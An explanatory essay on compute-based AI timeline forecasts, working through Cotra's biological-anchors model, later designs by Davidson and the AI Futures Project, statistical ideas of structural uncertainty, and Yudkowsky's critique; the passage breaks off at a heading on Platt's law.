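# Views of AI timelines that compute-based forecasting models cannot express

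## How a compute-based model produces a date for advanced AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of ability. Forecasters have based timelines on surveys of experts, the history of other technologies and trends in what existing systems can do. In a compute-anchored model, the forecaster instead estimates how much computation it would take to train advanced AI and how much a developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the year in which a developer could first afford enough. Many critics dispute only the numbers, but others reject the calculation itself, and understanding their objections requires a fairly exact picture of how it works.

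The standard example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The report tries to forecast when we will have transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, her colleague Tom Davidson defines TAI numerically as AI that makes world economic output grow by about 20–30% a year, compared with about 3% today. Because the definition depends on AI's effects, a system that could do every desk job as well as people would not count if nobody deployed it.

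A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is defined by abilities and means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions vary, and some forecasters predict something between the two. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, is about AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

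Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* explains that Cotra estimates when a developer could afford to train a single model such that many running copies of it would have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Training one giant model is a brute-force way to achieve this, and somebody may find a cheaper one, so the resulting date can serve as a soft upper bound, meaning that the true date is likely, though not certain, to be earlier. One reason to base a forecast on computation is that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades before anyone had the computing power to make them competitive. Computation also has a unit of measurement, which "ideas" and "data" lack.

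### The affordability rule

The calculation uses four quantities. The training requirement is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, needed to train the target system with the algorithms of a given year, which is 2020 in Cotra's model. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The price of computation determines how many FLOP a dollar buys. Willingness to spend is how much some developer would spend on one training run.

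The last three combine into effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose that in year t the biggest spender pays S(t) dollars for a training run, that a dollar buys P(t) FLOP, and that algorithms are A(t) times as efficient as in 2020. Then

E(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)

and the system becomes affordable in the first year in which E(t) ≥ R, where R is the training requirement with 2020 algorithms. One can equally well leave E as physical computation and let R shrink as algorithms improve, which is how Cotra does her bookkeeping. The date comes out the same.

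Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks in 2020. They found that the best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than the best of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three and a half years, and capped the total gain. Epoch AI report that she assumed the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

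A worked example, with numbers chosen for illustration only, shows how such rates turn into a date. Let the requirement stand 11 orders of magnitude (11 factors of ten) above what a developer can afford today, and let effective compute grow 3.6-fold a year. Each year then closes log₁₀(3.6), or about 0.56, of an order of magnitude, and the gap closes in

11 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 20 years.

With rates like Cotra's, spending doubles every two years, prices halve every two and a half, and the requirement halves every two. Effective compute then grows about 2.6-fold a year, and the same gap takes 26 years to close. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about two years under either set of rates. But the division works only while the rates hold, and in Cotra's model they eventually change. If the largest run costs a billion dollars in 2025, doubling every two years takes it to the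 1% ceiling in the early 2040s, and from then on spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

### Where the training requirement comes from

Trends supply a first guess at prices, spending and algorithms, but not at R, the training requirement, because nobody has trained a transformative model. Cotra therefore turned to the human brain, the one available example of general intelligence, and used what she called biological anchors, which are estimates of R taken from quantities in biology. She used six because it is far from obvious which biological quantity corresponds to "training".

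Three of the six start from the brain's running speed, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She supposed that a transformative model would need about ten times that, 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which the model handles as much material as a person handles in one second. A neural network of that speed, built like those of 2020, would contain some 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra extrapolated how many from existing machine learning. The requirement is then a product:

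training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples)

The middle factor is the effective horizon length, roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text and might be months or years for learning a new profession. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges: a short horizon of one second to 17 minutes, a medium one of 17 minutes to about a week and a half, and a long one with a median of about a year. Each step up multiplies the typical horizon by about a thousand and the estimated training compute by more than a thousand.

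The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but replaces the count of adjustable numbers with the information in human DNA, about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. Its rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains, and that engineers might be able to do something similar.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds (32 years), that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because existing systems already needed far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. She then raised it again on economic grounds. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly a million dollars. She reasoned that if that much computation or a little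 more were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. So she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which left the lifetime anchor with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation performed by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to humans. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ individuals were alive at any moment. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

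She gave each anchor a spread of values around its median, and a weight, meaning her probability that the true requirement looks the way that anchor predicts:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed; seconds to minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
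| Genome | Brain speed; size of the genome; years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed; minutes to days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed; months to years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement higher than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

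These figures come from Cotra's text. Secondary accounts sometimes differ. Epoch AI, for instance, weights the short horizon at 15% and the long horizon at 20%, and some accounts put the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the result of her multiplication.

Cotra presents the weights as judgments. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as the naive default, since it doesn't assume any shortcuts. She put more weight on the medium horizon because she expected researchers to find a way to teach long-term skills without running every example for months. The 10% at the bottom of the table is for the possibility that even rerunning all of evolution's computation would not be enough. She assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century. She could see someone defending 25% for this possibility, but not 50%.

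### From a requirement to a probability for each year

With R spread over more than a dozen orders of magnitude, the affordability rule yields a probability for each year instead of a single date. For any year t,

P(affordable by t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ ≤ Eᵢ(t))

where wᵢ is the weight of anchor i and Rᵢ its uncertain requirement. Effective compute carries the index too, because Cotra let algorithms improve at different speeds under different anchors. In the year when effective compute reaches 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, say, the medium-horizon anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, while most of the short-horizon anchor's 20% is already in the total. The "none of these" row never contributes anything, so the total can't exceed 90%.

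The model puts the probability at about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100; a comparison of timeline models by Epoch AI has the last figure as 78%. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 so as not to suggest more precision than she had. She also thought the output too high for the near term, where regulation or some other unforeseen bottleneck could intervene, and too low for the later decades, by which time researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. (The median now looks too late, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged in 2026.)

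Cotra published a spreadsheet with the report so that readers could change the model's parameters, such as the halving time of prices, the spending ceiling, and the weight on the evolution anchor. Changing a parameter does not change the model structure, which is the set of quantities in the model and how they are connected. For example, a user can set the genome anchor's weight to zero or make algorithms improve twice as fast, but the model still places the date where effective compute meets the requirement. When Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that most of her effort had gone into the high-level structure and that she had not yet pinned down many of the input parameters.

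### Two later designs

In Cotra's model, the forecaster fixes the pace of progress in chips and algorithms in advance, so AI cannot affect it. Davidson published a model in 2023 that removed this restriction. It also has a training requirement measured in effective compute, but for AGI, which he defined as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. As effective compute grows, AI gradually takes over those tasks, including tasks in the research that improves chips and algorithms. This automation makes effective compute grow faster, which allows more automation. In the worked example, the 3.6 would rise as the gap narrows, so the last few orders of magnitude would take less time than the first. Davidson was mainly interested in how long this final stretch would take, from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

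The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, measures progress toward advanced AI by task length instead of compute. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes at some fixed rate, such as 50%. The group extrapolates the growth of task length, estimates how long a task AI must handle before it can automate the work of programmers at an AI company, and goes on from there to more capable systems. In the group's more recent modelling, effective compute still helps drive the growth in task length. But the group bases the required task length on the measured performance of existing AI systems, without using an estimate of the brain's computation.

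## What it means for a model to be unable to express a view

Anyone who disagrees with Cotra's median of 2052 can change a few parameters in her spreadsheet and get a different year. Many critics disagree only about those numbers, but a person can also get the dates they believe in out of a model while rejecting everything it uses to produce them. A model matches a view's dates if its parameters can be chosen so that it gives the same probability for every year as the view does. It matches the view's reasons if, with those parameters, it also changes its forecast in the same way in response to the same evidence. A model must match a view's reasons to express the view fully.

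### Why almost any dates will fit

Matching the dates is so easy that success tells us very little. Take any view, and let G(t) be the probability it gives to AGI arriving by year t. Suppose that effective compute, E(t), rises all the time. Nobody has measured the training requirement R, so the user has to supply a probability distribution for it, and can choose one such that, for every year,

P(R ≤ E(t)) = G(t).

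If the view gives a 30% chance by 2040, for example, the user puts 30% of the probability on requirements no larger than the effective compute of 2040. If it gives 35% by 2041, the user puts another 5% on requirements between the effective compute of 2040 and that of 2041. The user puts any probability of "never" on requirements larger than effective compute will ever reach. The affordability rule then returns G(t), because the user put it in.

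This requires three conditions. Effective compute has to keep rising, because no choice of R can make AGI become affordable in a year when E doesn't grow. The fitted requirement has to lie above today's effective compute, or the model would place AGI in the present. And the user must be able to change the whole requirement distribution. Someone who can only reweight Cotra's six anchors is mixing six fixed curves and can't match every G exactly.

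### An idea that could come in any year

Suppose somebody thinks that AGI awaits one missing idea, that no amount of computation can substitute for it, and that researchers are equally likely to find it in any year. Statisticians call the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, a hazard rate. Let the hazard be 3.47% a year, acting continuously. Then

G(t) = 1 − e^(−0.0347t)

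which gives 29.3% by year 10 and 50% by year 20.

Now fit a compute-anchored model to those dates. Let effective compute grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, half of it from physical compute and half from better algorithms. By year 20 it stands ten orders of magnitude above today's level, so that is where the fitted requirement has its median. Effective compute takes 2x years to climb x orders of magnitude, so the probability that the requirement lies no more than x above today's level is

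1 − e^(−0.0693x).

The fitted model now matches the idea-based view in every year, but it replaces a chance per year with a chance per order of magnitude of effective compute (about 6.7% for each one). If effective compute grows at a different speed, the two will give different forecasts.

Suppose a treaty freezes physical compute for ten years while algorithms keep improving as before. By year ten, effective compute has grown by 2.5 orders of magnitude, the amount the user had expected by year five. The fitted model therefore gives a 15.9% probability of AGI by year ten. The person waiting for the idea still says 29.3%, because the treaty doesn't affect the search for ideas. If effective compute instead grows twice as fast as expected, it reaches the level expected for year 20 in year ten, and the fitted model gives 50%, while the person waiting for the idea still says 29.3%.

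| What happens over ten years | Fitted model, AGI by year ten | Idea-based view, AGI by year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows as expected | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Physical compute is frozen | 15.9% | 29.3% |
| Effective compute grows twice as fast | 50% | 29.3% |

The doubling is plausible. Astral Codex Ten reports, from Epoch AI's data, that effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. That is slightly more than one order of magnitude a year, a little under half of it from algorithms. If someone had fitted the model at half an order of magnitude a year and then entered the measured growth, their probability would have risen sharply even though they hadn't changed their mind about anything.

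The model also has no input for the evidence that matters most to the person waiting for the idea. If a laboratory found the idea tomorrow, that person's probability would jump to nearly 100%. To get the same result from the model, the user would have to work out the answer without it and then change the distribution of R by hand to match.

The example makes the strong assumption that the search for ideas does not depend on computing power. Researchers test ideas by running experiments that use computing power, and someone who thinks this matters would lower the hazard during the freeze. If the hazard in each year were proportional to the orders of magnitude of computing power gained that year, the fitted model would match that person's reasons exactly. Many people who think ideas are the bottleneck presumably hold a view between these two, and for them the model is partly right.

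### Four ways a view can stand to the model

Users can express some disagreements just by setting a parameter to an extreme value. For example, someone who thinks engineers will have to repeat all of evolution's computation can put full weight on the evolution anchor. The resulting forecast may look eccentric, but it responds to evidence the way that person's own forecast would. Cheaper chips, for instance, would move both dates earlier.

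For other views, the user can make the model match only the predicted dates. The frozen-compute example shows this for the view that AGI depends on an undiscovered idea, which has the same chance of being found each year until someone finds it.

Sometimes the model can't reproduce even the dates of a view, because the view includes a compute requirement that the world has already met. Someone might think that one of today's data centres could train AGI if anyone knew how, and that finding out how will take about twenty years. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is among those who think the requirement is low.) If the user enters that low requirement, the model outputs that AGI is affordable now. If the user instead enters the requirement with today's algorithms, it may be that no amount of computation would be enough, and then the model outputs "never". The model gives a median of twenty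 years only if the user enters a number that the person holding the view thinks is false.

Cotra reports that ruling out training requirements that were already affordable in 2020 removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's. She argues that if such a requirement were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. This is good evidence about the methods of 2020 but hardly any about a method nobody had invented, since no company could have paid for a training run that used it. Cotra allowed that better algorithms might eventually push the requirement below 10²³ FLOP, but in her model algorithms improve along a steady trend, so the forecast date still depends partly on computing power.

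A critic may also deny that there is any such number as "the computation needed to train AGI", arguing that the amount depends on a design that nobody has yet. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument, writing that Cotra's estimates "may not be about properties that the first successful AGI design even has" (quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*). He suggested, for instance, that the design might contain a large component that isn't a neural network.

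Whatever design comes first will have used some number of FLOP, and a forecaster can be uncertain about that number as about any other. But this doesn't justify the affordability rule, which treats R as a target already in place while E grows towards it. If discovering the design determines the number, then knowing the number in advance wouldn't tell anyone when the discovery will happen.

This assumes that the critic has dates to match. Some people, such as Yudkowsky, decline to give any for AGI, which leaves no G(t) to put into the formula. Declining is different from being very unsure, because a user who spreads the probability evenly over thirty orders of magnitude has still committed to a median and to a chance of AGI by next year. Other views give only part of the curve. For example, "more likely than not before 2050" gives one inequality that infinitely many curves satisfy, so a modeller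 who picks one of them is making up the rest of the opinion.

### Parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty

Statisticians have established terms for this problem. In *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is about what values to use within a chosen model structure, from model uncertainty, which is about which structure to choose. Other writers call the second kind structural uncertainty.

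Their example compares two operations for an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. A trial had followed patients for an average of three years, and the model extrapolated the results to the rest of their lives. With the standard assumptions, the newer operation had a 1.1% probability of being cost-effective. Three of those assumptions concerned effects on death rates that might not exist. Dropping any one of them raised the probability to between 2% and 8%, and dropping all three raised it to 52%. Varying only the other numbers would have missed most of the uncertainty.

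Jackson and colleagues treat these choices as structural because each is about whether an effect belongs in the model at all. They point out, though, that one could treat the same choices as parameters by starting from a larger model that contains every effect, where setting an effect to "no difference" removes it. So whether a disagreement is about a parameter or about structure depends on the model one starts from.

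The same move works for AI timelines. We can add a switch to the compute-anchored model that determines whether affordability or the discovery of an idea sets the date. The extended model can then express a mixture of these reasons, which the original could not. For example, someone who gives the idea a 40% chance of being the real bottleneck would lower their probability from 29.3% to 21.3% (0.6 × 15.9% + 0.4 × 29.3%) in response to the ten-year freeze.

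A user might try to get the same effect without a switch by counting the idea as algorithmic progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra distinguished steady improvements in algorithms from a "breakthrough" that takes training from impossible to feasible. But to match the reasons behind the view, algorithmic efficiency would have to leap at a random date that doesn't depend on spending or chip prices. If the leap is big enough, it alone determines the date of AGI, so the user has built an idea-based model inside a compute-based one.

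Extending the model may make its forecasts worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that this happens when there is too little data to estimate all the parts of a large model, and there is no data on how often somebody finds the last idea needed for AGI. The existing evidence may also not show which candidate structure is right. In *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010) tried several curves for how the risk of death rises with age among heart patients. All the curves fitted the study data reasonably well, but they diverged at the oldest ages, where there was little data and the forecast of lifetime benefit relied on them. Similarly, the compute-based and idea-based models above agree perfectly until growth departs from what the user expected.

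Fitting can hide a structural error. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) counts a structural error as detectable when no parameter values can bring a model into line with observations, even after allowing for uncertainty in both. A compute-anchored model with a free choice of R could fit any set of dates, so it would have no detectable error by this test. The method leaves out observations that the model cannot reproduce, because including them forces the parameters to compensate for the model's faults. *Think before you fit*, a 2025 review of parameter fitting in biology, similarly notes that parameters fitted to a wrong model are specific to that model and need not be true physical values. The fitted requirement in the worked example, ten orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, is such a parameter, so it would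 be a mistake to quote it as what the person waiting for an idea thinks AGI requires.

### When the true model is not on the list

In 1994, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified modelling problems by whether the list of candidate models, M, includes the true process. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes their three categories. In an M-closed problem, one of the listed models is true, but nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true process is not on the list. The modeller can specify a belief about it, but uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, the modeller knows that the true process is not on the list and cannot write it down.

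A forecaster can model when somebody will find a missing idea without being able to describe the idea, so a missing idea doesn't by itself make forecasting AGI an M-open problem. A constant hazard rate is one such model, and it can be written in one line. If the list contains only compute-anchored models, a person who believes in a constant hazard rate faces an M-complete problem, which they can fix by adding that model to the list. The problem is M-open for somebody who thinks we have no basis for any hazard rate, which is close to declining to give dates.

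The category matters because of how statisticians combine models. In Bayesian model averaging, the modeller gives each model on a list a starting probability, multiplies it by how well the model predicted the data, and rescales the results to add up to 100%, even if every model on the list is wrong. As Yao explains, if the true model isn't on the list, the procedure almost always ends up giving all the weight to the listed model closest to the truth as data accumulate, even if others are nearly as close, and the combined forecast becomes overconfident. A forecaster who applied it to Cotra's anchors could learn which anchor was least wrong, but could not conclude from any amount of data that training requirements don't set the date.

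Mark Steel notes in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) that some statisticians see a contradiction in giving probabilities to models while knowing that none of them is true. He also quotes a defence that a mixture of wrong models can approximate a model outside the list better than any single one can. This defence is right for dates, and the free choice of R is the extreme case. But every compute-anchored model responds to a freeze in computing power, so a mixture of them does too.

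### Reserving probability for "none of these"

A forecaster can admit that the list may be incomplete by setting aside some probability, q, for "none of these hypotheses". The forecast then becomes

P(AGI by t) = (1 − q) × P(by t, if one of the hypotheses is right) + q × P(by t, if none is).

The last term needs a value, but by construction none of the listed hypotheses provides one. A forecaster who won't guess the value can only give a range. The lower end assumes that AGI won't arrive by an unlisted route before t, and the upper end assumes that it certainly will.

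Cotra reserves 10% of her probability for "none of these", but this covers only requirements above the evolution anchor. The arbitrary "dummy distribution" she drew for it on her charts has no effect on the timeline. She counted the whole 10% as no transformative AI this century, which puts her 50% probability by 2052 at the lower end of a range. The upper end is 60%, which assumes that transformative AI is certain by then in the reserved case. With the 25% reserve she thought defensible, and the other weights scaled down in proportion, the range would be about 42% to 67%.

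She kept the reserve small because machine learning had already achieved a lot with little computation. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than she estimated animal nervous systems had performed in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was plainly more capable than the first animals with neurons. She also thought that engineers could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of the abilities they wanted. These are good reasons to doubt that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, but they don't bear on whether a requirement is the right thing to estimate.

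Her table represents structural doubts as large numbers. She thought the requirement might exceed the long-horizon estimate if, for example, existing training methods got stuck and never found a transformative model, even among networks large enough to contain one. If the methods get stuck at every scale, there is no requirement to estimate, but her framework has to record a very high one.

Her anchors are also broader than their names suggest. A successful training run of a kind she hadn't imagined would count for whichever anchor's range included its computation. The model can therefore accommodate many surprising designs, as long as their arrival dates still depend on their training costs. It can't accommodate a design that is cheap to train but arrives late because nobody thought of it sooner, or an unlisted route that arrives early for reasons unrelated to training computation. Enlarging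 the reserve doesn't help with the early route, because it only lowers the forecast probability.

Cotra considered other routes, but outside the calculation. In passages quoted in Karnofsky's reply, she notes that her probabilities should be underestimates because other routes exist. She thought that other distortions pushed the opposite way, and decided to read the output as a rough central estimate. She admitted that she was combining many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would keep separate. Her allowance for unlisted routes is therefore part of how she interprets the result, and the spreadsheet has no cell for changing it.

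## The objection that biology tells us nothing about when AGI arrives

The best-known attack on Cotra's report is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021. He argues that no biological quantity, however carefully measured, can be used to predict when AGI will arrive, so he does not propose a better anchor. He says Cotra should have discarded the calculation and started again.

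He wrote the essay as a dialogue between himself and several imagined opponents, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, a character called "OpenPhil", and a man named Humbali who keeps asking him to be humbler. Since he wrote nearly all the lines, the arguments and admissions he gives to "OpenPhil" aren't Open Philanthropy's own. Holden Karnofsky, its chief executive at the time, published a reply the same month.

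### Three quantities, one of which has a graph

Yudkowsky thinks we can safely predict that AGI will come eventually, because human brains show that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress on it. Predicting the year is much harder. He points out that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but two years before each arrived, some still said it was fifty years off.

On his account the year depends on the hardware available at time t, H(t), on how much people know about cognition and algorithms, K(t), and on a function R that gives the hardware needed to build AGI at each level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible when

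H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Hardware improves and knowledge accumulates, so the left side rises, the right side falls, and at some point they meet. Anyone can graph H, but nobody has a unit for K, and even a perfect graph of K would be useless without R, about which he says we know almost nothing. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If aliens assured us the law was exact, we would know the danger was growing but couldn't date the catastrophe without knowing today's minimum.

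This is close to the affordability rule. Cotra's requirement also falls as algorithms improve, so she and Yudkowsky both expect available computation to rise until it meets a falling requirement. They disagree about whether anyone can predict how the requirement will fall. Cotra takes its starting level from biology and lowers it at her rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky rejects both the starting level and the rate. He expects researchers to find a method that uses computation differently, and he doesn't think a steady rate of improvement can represent that change.

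His evidence is how often the methods have changed. When Moravec was writing in the 1980s, a chess program was a search procedure that somebody wrote and then ran. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to improve a single model with that much extra computing power. The enormous training runs whose cost Cotra estimates became normal only later, and nobody in 1988 could have known to make that estimate.

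Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, wrote the most popular comment on the essay. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, and that much progress in software came from having better hardware. If he is right, K partly follows H, and we can learn more about the falling line from a graph of hardware than Yudkowsky allows.

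*Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of the dispute, reprints evidence from chess. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, looked at what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer championship. With modern algorithms, a team could have won on about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, and with modern hardware, on far less than a thousandth. But the old programs could not reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, so by that measure software mattered more. The comparison therefore supports Shulman if existing methods can reach AGI and Yudkowsky if they can't, which is the point on which the two sides disagree.

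### Moravec, Kurzweil and the evolution estimate

Yudkowsky's main precedent is Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended the trend in computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. As Yudkowsky tells it, Moravec concluded that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good, but human-level AI did not follow.

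Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters who base AGI timelines on biology keep replacing one biological quantity with another, while still assuming that some such quantity determines what the first AGI will need. Moravec used the computation needed to run a brain. Around 2006, somebody on the internet instead added up all the computation that evolution had performed on the way to humans. Yudkowsky recalls the answer as about 10⁴³ operations, which is near Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹. Cotra also estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the evolution figure at the time because it was for a method that required no idea of how to design a mind, and people were bound to find a method that needed less computation.

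Yudkowsky also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, by 2023. Yudkowsky objects to Kurzweil's expectation that hardware would keep improving along the same curve for decades after human-level AI, because AI systems that thought thousands of times faster than people would presumably speed up chip research. A compute-anchored model can account for this, as Davidson's does by letting automated research increase the growth rate of effective compute.

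Several readers disputed Yudkowsky's account of Moravec. Christiano quoted a passage from the book in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. He read Moravec as predicting large effects from AI between those dates. Another commenter pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. On either reading, it was too early for Yudkowsky to cite the forecast as a failure.

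Karnofsky thinks that Moravec did well even if he meant 2010 to 2020, since most people in 1988 would have said that AI of this kind was nowhere close. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, which would make Moravec wrong by some decades on a question that hardly anybody else took seriously. Yudkowsky seemed to expect AGI sooner than that, which would put Moravec's forecast closer still. But this only compares one forecast with another. Even an accurate date wouldn't show that Moravec's method was sound. Yudkowsky tells his imaginary Moravec that strong AI could still arrive in 2010, because a bad argument for a date doesn't make the date wrong.

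### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky rejects all the biological quantities at once by comparing computation with electricity. Forecasts based on computation take a resource that brains consume, assume that AGI will need a comparable amount, and predict that AGI will arrive when that amount becomes available. He says that if this reasoning were valid, it would also work for electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

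Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation in completely different ways as well. He thinks comparing their computation looks more promising than comparing their energy use only because we know less about it. We know how neurons pump ions and how transistors switch, so we can see that the energy comparison is hopeless. He expects that the computation comparison would look just as hopeless if we understood equally well how a brain produces thought from its operations and how the first AGI will. Someone who can predict that learning these details would lower their confidence in the comparison should lower it now.

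*Biological Anchors* includes its own parody, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the Moon travels through space, he takes its diameter as the length a ship needs, and estimates it at about 350 kilometres (a tenth of the true figure). The longest ships have reached 200 metres, and their length doubles every 18 years. Ships must therefore become 1,750 times longer, which takes 10.8 doublings, so he predicts the first spaceship in 2052. He extrapolates ship length, which he can measure, but leaves out the need for rockets.

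In a reply that the review quotes, Karnofsky lists the conditions under which he would take a forecast based on power use seriously. AI performance would have to improve systematically as power use rose. AI would have to show roughly insect-like abilities at about the power use of an insect, and start succeeding at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. And no better measure could be available. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions and power use doesn't.

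The cases do differ on the first condition, because more computation in training makes AI systems better, whereas a longer hull gets nobody nearer to space. But that difference doesn't establish how much computation human-level ability takes. Karnofsky needs the comparison with animals for that, and this comparison is much weaker. The review responds "Impressive at what?" to Cotra's observation that AlphaStar, when running, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive.

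The reviewer found a different comparison more persuasive. A table in Cotra's report compares natural systems with engineered ones that do the same job, and the natural ones are usually better by a few orders of magnitude. That suggests the gap between a brain and an AI might also be finite and fairly modest. However, the estimates in the table span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than natural systems a few decades ago and may overtake them in a few more decades. People could also measure these gaps because both systems existed, but for general intelligence we have only the natural one.

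### Many estimates and wide error bars

Cotra used six anchors, each with a wide spread of values, but Yudkowsky gives her little credit for this. Returning to his joke law, he imagines someone who guesses the IQ needed to destroy the world in several ways, puts wide margins of error on each guess, and combines the results. He says the combination is still nonsense, because "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you."

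There is a simple statistical reason for this. Suppose that each of n estimates differs from the truth by an error they all share, b, and an error of its own, eᵢ. Then

error of the average = b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

If the separate errors are independent, adding more estimates shrinks the second term but not b, the shared error. Cotra's six anchors use different biological quantities, but they all assume that a biological quantity is informative and that affordability sets the date, so an error in either assumption affects all six.

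The agreement between the anchors is therefore weak evidence. *Biological Anchors* notes that four of the six give dates within about twenty years of 2050, even though the underlying estimates span seventeen orders of magnitude, and raises the possibility that this agreement reflects the truth. A more mundane explanation is that Cotra converted all six into dates using much the same forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms. When effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, estimates that differ by ten orders of magnitude give dates only 24 years apart.

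Humbali, the character who wants more humility, also uses the wide spread to argue that 2050 is a base rate, the figure people should start from when they know nothing specific about a case. He says anyone unsure of their own view should move toward it. Yudkowsky replies that a base rate has to come from similar cases. He argues that people designing an AGI are not similar enough to evolution producing a brain, and that wide error bars don't make them more similar.

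Humbali then argues mathematically that a forecast concentrated on the next few decades is more definite than one spread over a century, so doubt should spread the forecast out and push AGI later. Yudkowsky asks him about a median of 50,000 years from now, which is extremely modest by Humbali's measure. With a constant chance per year, that median implies a 98.6% probability of no AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Doubting an argument should move people back toward what they would have believed without it, and that need not be a later date.

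Yudkowsky says explicitly that Open Philanthropy didn't argue like Humbali, and Karnofsky mostly agrees with him here. If someone expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Karnofsky doesn't think Cotra's report gives them any positive reason to change their mind. He values it mainly as a corrective to the common assumption that AGI won't arrive for a very long time.

### Platt's law

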